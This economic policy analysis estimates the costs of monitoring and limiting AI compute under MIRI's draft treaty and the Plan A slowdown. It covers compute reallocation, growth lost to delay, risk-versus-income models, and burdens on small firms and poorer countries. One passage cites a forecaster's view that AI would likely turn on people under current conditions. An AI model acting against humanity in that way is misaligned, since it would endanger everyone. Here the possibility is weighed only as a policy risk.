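### Disclosure, reallocation and a halt

Disclosure alone would not change what any chip does. It might still move share prices if investors learned that a company earned money from less of its compute than they had thought. But the company would be just as productive as before, and investors would probably have found out eventually.

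A slowdown would change how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen illustrate this by comparing a company developing AI at full speed with the same company under a cap on research into making models more capable. Their percentages add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding.

| Use of compute | Full speed | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
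| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety filters | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The idle share stays the same only if customers want 2.7 times as much computing as they get now. In spring 2026 they clearly wanted more than they were getting. Some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude were using up five-hour allowances in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Lennart Heim, an AI compute researcher, told the magazine that companies preferred rationing customers to raising prices. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes how Microsoft's cloud business grew more slowly than investors had expected because the company kept scarce chips for its own products and researchers.

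If the unmet demand were too small to fill the extra capacity, companies could cut prices. If each 1% cut increased use by about 1.5%, prices would have to fall by nearly half to fill the capacity, but revenue from customers would rise by 39%. If each 1% cut increased use by only 0.8%, prices would have to fall by 71%, and revenue would drop by 22%. Users would benefit from cheaper AI in both cases.

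However, investment in new compute could fall even if existing chips stay busy. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and plans to have 300 next year, with 19%, or 57 units, still serving customers. If 51% served customers instead, the company could provide those 57 units from a total of only 112, so it would need to buy 12 new units instead of 200. If customers wanted 120 units, because many of them had been rationed before, the company would need 235 in total and would buy 135, about a third fewer than planned. Investment would therefore fall less if more customers were waiting for compute.

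Total AI investment would fall by a smaller percentage than this company's, because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. A one-third cut in the $1 trillion the world spends on data centres would remove about $330 billion, or 0.3% of world output, before knock-on effects.

Companies might cut investment further if they no longer expected to have better models to sell. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price per token for a given level of AI performance falls by about 97% a year, so a company with only last year's model would soon face rivals selling something as good for much less. Banks might therefore refuse to lend for new data centres even while the existing ones were full. Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by Roytburg, expects a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to encourage their rivals to catch up, which would keep spending high. That could happen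 under Plan A, which would allow dozens of companies to catch up, but not if every company had to stop.

MIRI's treaty would stop the training of more capable models, possibly for decades, which would remove the reason for much of the planned data-centre construction. Companies could still expand to serve more users of existing models. If spending on data centres nevertheless fell by 80%, the direct loss would be $800 billion, or about $1.2 trillion after knock-on effects. A $15 trillion fall in share prices would add about $450 billion. The total would be 1.4% of world output, enough to cut growth in a normal year from 3% to 1.6%. This would seriously damage the global economy, even before counting any growth lost later for lack of better models. But the damage would come from the halt in training, and the inspectors and equipment needed for monitoring would cost perhaps a hundredth as much.

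### Phasing and advance notice

Governments could soften the shock by phasing in a limit. In the same example, the company could keep research at 64 units and use every new chip for other work. Research would fall to 20% of its compute once it had 320 units in total. Customers would then have about 163 units, more than eight times what they had before. American AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If customer demand tripled every year, the company would reach this point in about two years without having to stop building.

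The drawback is that research would continue at its present level during those two years, whereas an immediate cap would cut it by 70%. Dean and Larsen want to move faster. In mid-November 2026, they estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A January start would give companies about six weeks to change their plans.

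One compromise is to agree on the conditions for a limit before anyone knows when it will apply. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources to activities such as serving users and developing new applications. Lenders could account for this risk from the start, for example by favouring data centres that could easily switch from research to serving customers.

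Share prices depend on expected profits, so they would still fall as soon as investors thought a limit was likely. Advance notice would mainly help builders and suppliers, who could finish existing orders and look for other work. But AI companies might also rush to train their largest models before the deadline, just as importers bought AI equipment early to avoid December's tariff. That would support investment for a while, but it would make the later fall steeper and bring forward the danger that the limit was meant to delay.

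## Growth lost when limits slow AI

A slump in data-centre building would do most of its harm within a few years. If a limit also delays better AI, everyone has to wait for whatever that AI would have produced. The value people give up by waiting is called an opportunity cost. It could be the largest cost of an AI agreement, because it depends on how much AI adds to the whole economy, while the cost of taps and inspectors depends on the size of the AI industry.

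Nearly all of it is a cost of limits, because neither counting chips nor disclosing their use holds up a new model.

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Any estimate of the growth lost to a delay will have the same spread.

### What economists expect AI to add

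*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, contains the most useful recent model for this purpose. The model covers the American economy up to the start of 2030 and divides AI's effect into three parts: the share of work tasks AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much more productive each use makes them. The productivity gain is roughly the product of the three, scaled down because wages are only 60% of income.

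In the paper's "substantial" scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, so AI does or helps with 12% of all work. Each use raises productivity by 57%, or 0.45 on the paper's logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 gives a productivity gain of about 3%. Output rises much more, by 8.3%, because AI makes it profitable to build more computers, machines and buildings. The country ends up with 14% more capital than it otherwise would, which accounts for about five percentage points of the increase in output.

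| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain from each use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was an output gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, but this is evidence only of what the public expects. Economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

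The model may understate the effect of fast AI progress. It assumes that AI speeds up scientific discovery, but this adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments. The model leaves out much of the feedback by which better AI helps to build better AI, and Korinek and colleagues call their figure for discovery a likely lower bound. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

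Epoch AI put more of this feedback into its own model, *GATE* (2025). Spending on chips and research produces "effective compute", computing power adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks and supply more "digital workers" for each one. Output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. In a model like this, a cap on compute reduces output more the longer it lasts, because it also prevents investment that would have produced later growth.

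*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that AI produces surges of growth in this model more easily than expected. But the model assumes that an ideal planner chooses all investment to benefit consumers. It also ignores shortages of training data and reduces progress in algorithms to a single number. The model is more useful for showing why compute might matter so much than for predicting how fast the economy will grow.

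In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years, even though they think AI's abilities are already exploding. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be remarkable, since incomes double in 15 years at 4.7% annual growth; at 16.6%, they rise tenfold. Moll has bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

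Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits an explosion. If machines can replace workers, the supply of workers no longer holds growth back. But they list five things that all have to go right:

1. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
2. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Firms have to find buyers for the output and invest to produce it.
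4. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value.
5. AI has to automate research so well that technology itself takes off.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose a tenth of all workers write software, and AI makes them ten times as productive. If people want no more software than before, nine in ten of those workers can move to other jobs, and total output rises by about 10%. Even if software took no labor at all, output would rise by only 11%. Further growth then depends on work that AI hasn't automated, such as care, construction and repairs.

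In practice, the disagreement is about how quickly AI's abilities turn into output, and a limit costs much less if that is slow anyway.

### What a one-year delay would cost

Korinek and colleagues measure AI's gains against an economy that grows by 2% a year without AI. The 8.3% gain in the substantial scenario comes on top of that growth, which a delay to AI would not affect. If the gain built up evenly over four years, it would add about two percentage points a year, so a one-year delay would leave output at the start of 2030 about 2% lower than it would have been.

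That figure is too low, because most of the gain comes after 2027. In the last year of the substantial scenario, the economy grows by 5.4%, which is 3.4 percentage points more than it would without AI. Delaying AI's whole contribution by a year therefore reduces output by 3.3%. The loss is larger in the extreme scenario.

| Loss of output at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
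| A year's delay, if gains build up in a straight line | 0.4% | 2% | 6% |
| A year's delay, on the scenario's own path | 0.4% | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| New models a year late, existing ones still spreading | 0.15% | 1.5% | 6% |

If the middle row applied to the whole world, the loss in the substantial scenario would be about $4 trillion a year, based on today's world output of $120 trillion. That is 27 times the cost of making the four largest companies' investment 20% more expensive. The actual loss would probably be lower, since many countries adopt new technology later than the United States.

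Moll and Imas's baseline implies a similar loss. If AI raises growth from 2% to 4–5%, each year of delay leaves output 2–3% lower for as long as the faster growth lasts.

These losses are measured at one moment, and they add up over time. By the start of 2030, a one-year delay would have cost roughly 6% of a year's output in the substantial scenario and 23% in the extreme one. If AI's contribution eventually levels off, the delayed economy catches up and the losses stop, with the total equal to one year of AI's full benefit. For example, if AI ended up doubling output, a one-year delay would cost one year of the output that the economy would have had without AI, spread over the time the doubling took.

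**Delaying only new models.** The middle row assumes that everything about AI stops for a year, including its spread to new users. No proposal would do that. MIRI's treaty and Plan A both let people keep using existing models, so it makes more sense to let adoption continue and delay only the growth in the range of tasks AI can affect and in the gain from each use.

In the substantial scenario, this means AI can affect about 25% of tasks at the start of 2030 instead of 30%, and saves slightly less on each one, but people still use it 40% of the time. With those numbers, the paper's equations give a loss of about 1.5%, less than half of the 3.3%. The loss shrinks by about as much in the extreme scenario.

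The same method gives a rough estimate of the effect of halting AI development. It assumes that AI's abilities stay at their mid-2026 level, when the paper estimates AI could affect 14% of tasks, and that only adoption continues. In the substantial scenario, output at the start of 2030 would be about 3.4% higher than without AI, compared with 8.3% higher if development continued. In the extreme scenario, the gain would be about 7% instead of 32%, so output would be nearly a fifth lower than if development continued.

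This probably overstates the loss from a halt. The 14% measures the tasks for which people already make significant use of Anthropic's Claude, and it counts the use of Claude as an assistant at only half weight. Existing models can do much that people haven't yet asked of them. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that even AI frozen at its abilities of July 2026 would, over about 20 years, change the economy as much as the internet did. A halt would also free research chips to serve customers, so existing models might spread faster.

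But the gap would widen every year. A one-year delay sets progress back by only a year, while a halt lasting decades would lose everything later models would have added. If AI would otherwise have raised growth from 2% to 4.5%, and a halt held it at 2%, output after 20 years would be about 38% lower than without the halt.

Monitoring itself would slow AI a little if it slowed chips down. If AI compute kept tripling every year, a 5% loss of computing speed would set AI back by about 17 days, and a 20% loss by about 74 days. In the substantial scenario, a 17-day delay would reduce output at the start of 2030 by 0.15%, about five times the 0.03% reduction from a 5% rise in equipment costs. A 20% loss of speed would reduce output by nearly 0.7%.

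This is another reason to prefer monitoring methods that take no computing power from the chips. It is also the best argument critics have that monitoring would be expensive even without limits on AI, but it holds only if monitoring slows the chips and growth depends strongly on computing power.

If monitoring also made a one-year delay 20 percentage points more likely, its share of the 3.3% loss would be about 0.7%.

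### Growth under Plan A

Plan A's supporters expect the economy to grow faster under their slowdown than most economists expect it to grow without one. The AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without a deal and ten years later under its plan. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, reports that American output in the scenario grows by a bit over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Seven years at 80% would make the economy about 60 times as large. The AI Futures Project says the deal is a recommendation but the effects it depicts are predictions.

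The growth comes from AI that matches top human experts by the mid-2030s, and from robots. AI does the office work and research, and robots do the physical work, including building more robots. Human labour then stops limiting production, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The countries in the deal keep the economy from more than doubling each year, partly by limiting growth in robot and compute production to fourfold a year.

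Under this cap, companies have to buy permits that cost around $200,000 per robot in 2032. That price reflects the growth the cap prevents, because a company would pay it only for a robot that produced much more than it cost to build. According to the review, the real price would be higher if Plan A's other assumptions were right. The review's own guess is that the economy would grow by 30–60% a year under weaker restrictions than the plan proposes, which would multiply output by 6 to 27 over seven years.

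Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist, rejects the figure of 50% growth in 2032. He argues that the economic model moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and fitted into real organisations, and then to robots that reproduce themselves. The AI Futures Project reproduces his criticism in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* and replies that it has explained its reasons at length and that Krier doesn't engage with them. Krier's objection is close to Moll and Imas's first condition, and nothing in the record of earlier technologies suggests that a whole economy can reorganise in two or three years.

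Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that if powerful AI is close, even a slow path would beat what ordinary enthusiasts hope for, with a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. He admits that he is "wrong about everything" if AI will bring only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

Any comparison of Plan A with business as usual has to use the same forecaster's assumptions for both. If someone expects growth of 80% a year, they can't dismiss a delay as minor, because each year of it would leave output about 43% lower. Someone who expects 4–5% would lose far less by waiting, but can't promise voters a boom under Plan A. Supporters who compare their own forecast of the slowdown with other people's forecasts of business as usual greatly understate the plan's economic cost.

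### Income against the risk of catastrophe

All these losses would occur only if faster AI went well, so they have to be weighed against any reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models when society should stop running AI. In the model, AI makes people richer for as long as it runs, but each year carries a small chance of extinction. The best time to stop is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of income, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. After that, more growth no longer justifies the risk.

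For example, suppose AI gives growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual chance of extinction, and a year of life is worth six years of income today. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, that takes 40 years, with incomes rising 55-fold and a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it takes four and a half years, with incomes rising 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

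Both cases assume the same growth and risk. They differ only in how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, which economists disagree about. In Jones's model, much more risk is also acceptable if AI lengthens lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does.

*The AI Dilemma: An Extension for EAs*, by Tom Houlden, extends the model to cover pauses. A coding error affected the original results on pausing. The corrected version, from August 2025, finds that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

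Lost output can also be compared directly with the risk of death. Jones (2025) points out in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to fight a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. If a life is worth $10 million, a little less than American regulators assume, people should be willing to pay $100,000 each to remove a 1% chance of dying. That is more than America's annual output per person, which is about $93,000.

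By this standard, a one-year delay has to make AI safer to be worthwhile, but not by much. In the substantial scenario, the delay costs about $6,000 per American by 2030, so it would need to cut the chance that everyone dies by 0.06 percentage points. In the extreme scenario, it would need to cut that chance by 0.2 points, and if AI eventually doubled output, by 0.9 points.

### Lives lost to delay

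These sums leave out the people whom better AI might have saved. These lives are central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case against a long delay. About 62 million people die each year, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

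His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. Launching would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97%. This result depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years, launching would lower life expectancy at any risk above 33%.

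Delaying the launch of superintelligence is better than never launching it, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Someone with an average of 40 years left to live has about a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. If launching today carries a 20% risk, waiting a year helps people now alive only if it lowers the risk to about 18%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, lowering the risk by about a third of a percentage point would be enough.

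The required two-point cut is over thirty times the 0.06-point cut that would justify the lost income in the substantial scenario. The stronger case against delay therefore depends mostly on hopes for medicine and little on economic forecasts.

In most of the cases Bostrom tries, the best delay is less than ten years. It is shortest when safety research is either very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He also suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

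The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If their lives count, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a very long wait, as Bostrom argued in 2003. He deliberately left this view out of the new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and wrote in a discussion of it that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, nevertheless reads the paper as favouring a rush and calls that position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

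Plan A can pass Bostrom's test, even though the test counts only people alive today. If 2.5% of them die each year, about 22% would die during a ten-year delay. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe under the plan at about 15%, so a person alive today would have about a 66% chance of living to benefit. Launching without a delay would give them a better chance only if the risk of catastrophe were below about a third. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so on his estimate the wait is worthwhile. Someone who puts that risk at 10% should reject the plan. The plan would do better if its expert-level AI cured major diseases during the 2030s, because fewer people would die while waiting.

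A 30-year halt is harder to justify in this way, because more than half of the people now alive would die before it ended. Even if the halt cut the risk to 5%, it would be worthwhile for people now alive only if launching now carried a risk above about 54%. MIRI thinks the risk is far higher, and this estimate explains most of its disagreement with Bostrom about timing.

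## The burden on small firms, consumers and poorer countries

Keeping inspectors at every large data centre would cost perhaps $7 billion a year, or less than 0.01% of world output. But companies and countries would not share that bill in proportion to what they can afford. Part of the cost of any inspection is about the same for a small site as for a large one, so it hurts the smallest owners most.

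### One audit bill, two companies

Suppose two cloud companies, one with yearly revenue of $10 million and the other with $10 billion, must each pay $500,000 a year for an audit. The audit costs the first company 5% of its revenue and the second 0.005%. If both normally have a 10% profit margin, the small company loses half its profit and the large one loses 0.05%. The small company can't easily raise its prices by 5% to cover the audit, because its competitor needs to raise prices by only 0.005%.

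Governments often deal with this by exempting small companies. In 2010, Congress permanently excused the smallest public companies from the outside audits that Sarbanes-Oxley requires. This is harder with AI chips. A cloud company that charges $2 per chip-hour and rents out its chips 70% of the time needs about 800 H100s to bring in $10 million a year, and those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. A disclosure scheme for the leading AI companies could exempt a company of that size, but MIRI's treaty could not.

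The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also affect much smaller owners of AI chips. Countries would have 120 days to register every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a monitored site. Any transfer of AI chips would then need approval and 14 days' notice. Owners could not scrap a broken chip or sell its parts without oversight. A university laboratory with 32 H100s could earn about $390,000 a year by renting them out, so a $500,000 audit would cost more than a year's rent.

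Scher and colleagues expect that some small owners would have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. They don't consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. At a typical American price of about $180 a month per kilowatt, space for the laboratory's chips would cost roughly $86,000 a year before electricity. Inspection would add only $16,000 a year if the site held 10,000 chips and its resident inspectors cost $5 million a year. The move would be harder for a hospital that keeps its chips on site so that patients' records never leave the building.

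Most AI start-ups rent their chips, so the fixed costs of monitoring would fall first on the cloud companies that serve them. Monitoring therefore poses a greater risk to small cloud companies than to small software companies.

### What Europe's data protection law did

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some of the best evidence on how a broad digital rule affects companies of different sizes. Since May 2018 it has required companies to protect personal data, keep records of how they use it, and respond when people ask to see or delete their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

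*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a large cloud provider's records of about 37,000 firms. It compares firms that used only European data centres with firms in the same industry, and with similar cloud use, that used only American ones. The two groups followed similar trends before the GDPR took effect. Two years afterwards, the firms using European data centres stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison group's trend implied.

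From these changes, Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR had the same effect on firms as a 22% rise in the cost of data. The increase was about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. But data is a small share of firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in other services and 0.1% in manufacturing. These estimates leave out fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, so the true gap between small and large firms is probably wider.

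The law also seems to have discouraged investment in new companies. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared funding for European and American start-ups from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the money invested fell by 13%. Deals by European investors fell by 13% and their value by 4.5%, but neither result was statistically significant. New companies and those that relied on data suffered most.

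*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that published the study, puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. That is less than 0.01% of the EU's output, and the effect weakened over time. Some of the money probably went to American start-ups instead, in which case the world lost less than Europe did. The summary discloses that two of the study's four economists had support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology-policy group.

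Investors reacted much more to the start of enforcement than to the law's passage. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier study by three of the same economists, found considerably smaller effects in the two years between passage and enforcement. Start-ups might therefore show little sign of trouble when governments sign a monitoring agreement, and lose funding only once inspections begin.

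The GDPR also helped large suppliers gain market share from small ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside companies supplied advertising, visitor statistics and other technology to more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. An earlier draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), attributed much of this increase to suppliers owned by Facebook and Google. However, one week is too short to show a lasting change.

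**How far this applies to chips.** The GDPR is in some ways harsher than monitoring would be, because it affects more than 20 million firms and its rules are vague. A company must take "appropriate" security measures, and may find out only later whether regulators agree that it did. A rule based on counting chips would be much easier to follow.

But compute can make up a far larger share of an AI company's costs than data does of an ordinary firm's. If monitoring made compute 5% more expensive, costs would rise by 0.05% for a manufacturer that spends 1% of its budget on AI, and by 2.5% for a start-up that spends half its budget on compute.

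The result on concentration probably applies best. A website can get into trouble over how a supplier handles data, so it has a reason to choose a supplier with a large legal department. An AI developer would have a similar reason to rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft, whose audits governments already accepted, instead of from a newcomer. If the loss of small competitors let the large cloud companies charge 10% more, customers would pay an extra $10 billion for every $100 billion of computing they rented. That could easily exceed the cost of the audits, but most of it would be a transfer from customers to cloud companies, so the loss to the world economy would be smaller.

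### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Most consumers would notice monitoring only through the price of AI services. If compute accounts for half the cost of a $20 monthly subscription, a 5% rise in the price of compute would add 50 cents a month. A more serious worry is that monitoring would eventually extend to people's own computers.

They probably would not do so soon. An H100 costs $30,000–40,000 and needs the cooling and power of a data centre. AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster than ordinary consumer processors at AI work, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. Scher and colleagues say inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their large, fast memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

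Linking many ordinary machines to train a model also works badly, because they spend too much time waiting for one another. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run using chips in scattered locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips.

However, a gaming computer does most of its work on a separate graphics card, so consumer processors are the wrong comparison for it. Answering this criticism online, one co-author of the draft treaty agreed that an H100 is probably less than ten times as powerful as a top consumer card. The co-author also expects the treaty to cover some desktop processors that Nvidia sells for AI work, which are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips. Losing the best consumer cards would be tolerable, the co-author thinks, but banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The co-author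 described these opinions as weakly held, and the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex.

When the US government tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China in October 2023, the new rules also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the company's best card for gamers. Nvidia designed a slightly slower version for Chinese customers.

The RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's computing power on the measure that both those rules and the draft treaty use, so about 48 of them in one building would exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Hardly any individual owns that many, but a film-effects studio or a large gaming café might. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware made for other purposes if people could use it effectively for AI, so these businesses would have to register or get an exemption.

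### Why coverage could widen

A limit that affects only data centres today could reach homes later, because training a model of a given ability takes less hardware each year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of three a year, and that each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. Together, these trends cut the hardware cost by a factor of 3.9 a year. A model that needs $500,000 worth of chips today would need about $8,400 worth in three years and $2,200 worth in four, roughly the price of a good gaming computer.

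Monitoring would also have to cover more sites if a government could split one training run among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s. If a government split it among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, inspectors would have to watch sites that draw only about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A government determined to cheat could afford to split the run even if that made it 30% more expensive.

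Coverage would have to widen further if a dangerous model already existed and anyone could download it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and people can run small models on a laptop.

However, companies with the most compute can use better algorithms too, so they may keep the most capable models. An agreement concerned only with the world's leading models could then continue to monitor only the largest sites. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors might need to focus only on the 50 largest data centres if everything went well, but they think monitoring will more likely have to cover much more compute over time.

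Wider coverage would be expensive mainly because there are so many small sites. If 1% of the world's AI compute were spread across sites with two H100-equivalents each, inspectors would have 100,000 sites to visit. Visiting each site once a year would cost €5.7 billion, assuming each visit cost €57,000, the IAEA's average for a nuclear check. That is 33 times the IAEA's verification budget.

**Privacy.** A camera in a commercial data centre reveals little about anyone's private life, but re-running the work done on a home computer could expose its owner's messages, photographs and medical questions. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring consumer hardware could violate privacy rights, but expect the danger from AI to be the overwhelming consideration in most cases. Critics therefore have reason to want a firm limit on coverage in the agreement itself.

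MIRI's draft treaty would ban most research on better algorithms to avoid this problem. If the ban worked perfectly, only cheaper hardware would reduce the cost, and $500,000 worth of chips would still cost about $36,000 after ten years. Without the ban, Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and write that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". The treaty therefore protects computer owners' privacy partly by restricting researchers.

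Plan A would let research continue and require AI companies to publish it. If consumer hardware production grew enough to be a danger, the plan suggests either capping it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI. A redesign would spare people any inspection at home, but the restriction might not last. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its new gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks, it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had found a way around it on most of the others. Blocking AI training without hurting gamers would also be harder than limiting mining, because many games now use the same circuits to sharpen their graphics.

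### Poorer countries

Countries have fixed costs too. If each member of an agreement needed a small office, costing $2 million a year, to keep its register and accompany inspectors, that would take 0.02% of the output of a $10 billion economy, about 3,000 times the share it would take in the United States. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, expects the cost of monitoring to make smaller countries hesitate to join, and wants richer members to share it. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for the central budget. The IAEA set a precedent by shielding poorer members from most of the cost of nuclear inspections for decades.

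Losing access to chips would hurt a country much more than paying for an office. Under the draft treaty, sales of AI chips would be approved by default for members and refused by default for everyone else. Non-members would also need permission to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made with the 28-nanometre process, introduced around 2011, or a newer one. Nearly every current phone and laptop contains such chips. If permission were slow or depended on politics, a poor country outside the treaty could suffer far more than any member would from inspections. This rule is meant to pressure countries to join, so its economic harm should be attributed to enforcement rather than monitoring.

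Members would face restrictions as well. The whole Executive Council would have to agree to any purchase of machines for making AI chips, so either the United States or China could stop another country from building its own AI chip industry.

In return, the MIRI team suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Lending 1,000 H100s to each of 100 countries would take only 100,000 chips, or 0.5% of the world's AI compute in May 2026, but would be worth about $1.75 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. Many of these countries have few AI chips and already rent computing from abroad, so they would gain something without giving up much. But a country can lose access to borrowed chips in a diplomatic dispute, when it could have kept using its own for a few years.

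Plan A promises "middle powers" a share of compute as a condition of joining. According to Astral Codex Ten, it forecasts that in 2035 about ten AI companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. The industry would be less concentrated than it is today, but nearly all countries would still be customers of another country's AI industry.

Money for poorer countries could come from AI companies. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes auctioning tradable permits for compute and using the proceeds to pay for AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. If the permits raised 1% of the almost $1 trillion the world spends on data centres, they would bring in nearly $10 billion a year, enough to pay for the example above five times over. However, such permits would limit compute, and disclosure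 alone would raise no money.

Rich countries have a mixed record on promises like these. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out CFCs and set up a fund that has since approved more than $4 billion for the work. On climate change, rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020 and reached that amount two years late. The ozone fund is the better model for an AI agreement because it had a narrower purpose and was backed by a treaty.

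Governments outside the United States and China have talked mostly about access to AI and rarely about inspections. When Washington announced its chip quotas in January 2025, two European commissioners objected, saying it was in America's own interest to let the EU buy advanced chips without limits. The following month about 60 countries, including India and China but not the United States or Britain, signed a statement in Paris that made wider access to AI a priority. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

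Malaysia has gone further and taken on some monitoring itself. In July 2025, under American pressure over smuggling, it began to require a permit and 30 days' notice before anyone exported American AI chips or moved them through the country. This did not secure its own supply of chips, and sixteen months later a new American licensing rule made most buyers in Malaysia wait for American permission.

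## Costs that monitoring would avoid

Supporters of monitoring argue that it would also save money, mainly because without it, countries under a strict agreement would have to switch off their AI chips.

### Why the draft treaty keeps chips running

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, MIRI's treaty calls for monitoring AI chips rather than getting rid of them, because the chips also run services such as ChatGPT.

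If the chips were destroyed, a country that broke the agreement would first have to rebuild its chip industry. Scher and colleagues think this might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to step in. The drafters decided that this extra time was not clearly worth the loss of every AI chip. They reasoned similarly about new chips. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests banning new AI chips if nobody could monitor production or prevent smuggling. Even then, inspectors would have to check that the factories had stopped making them, so a shutdown would still involve some monitoring costs.

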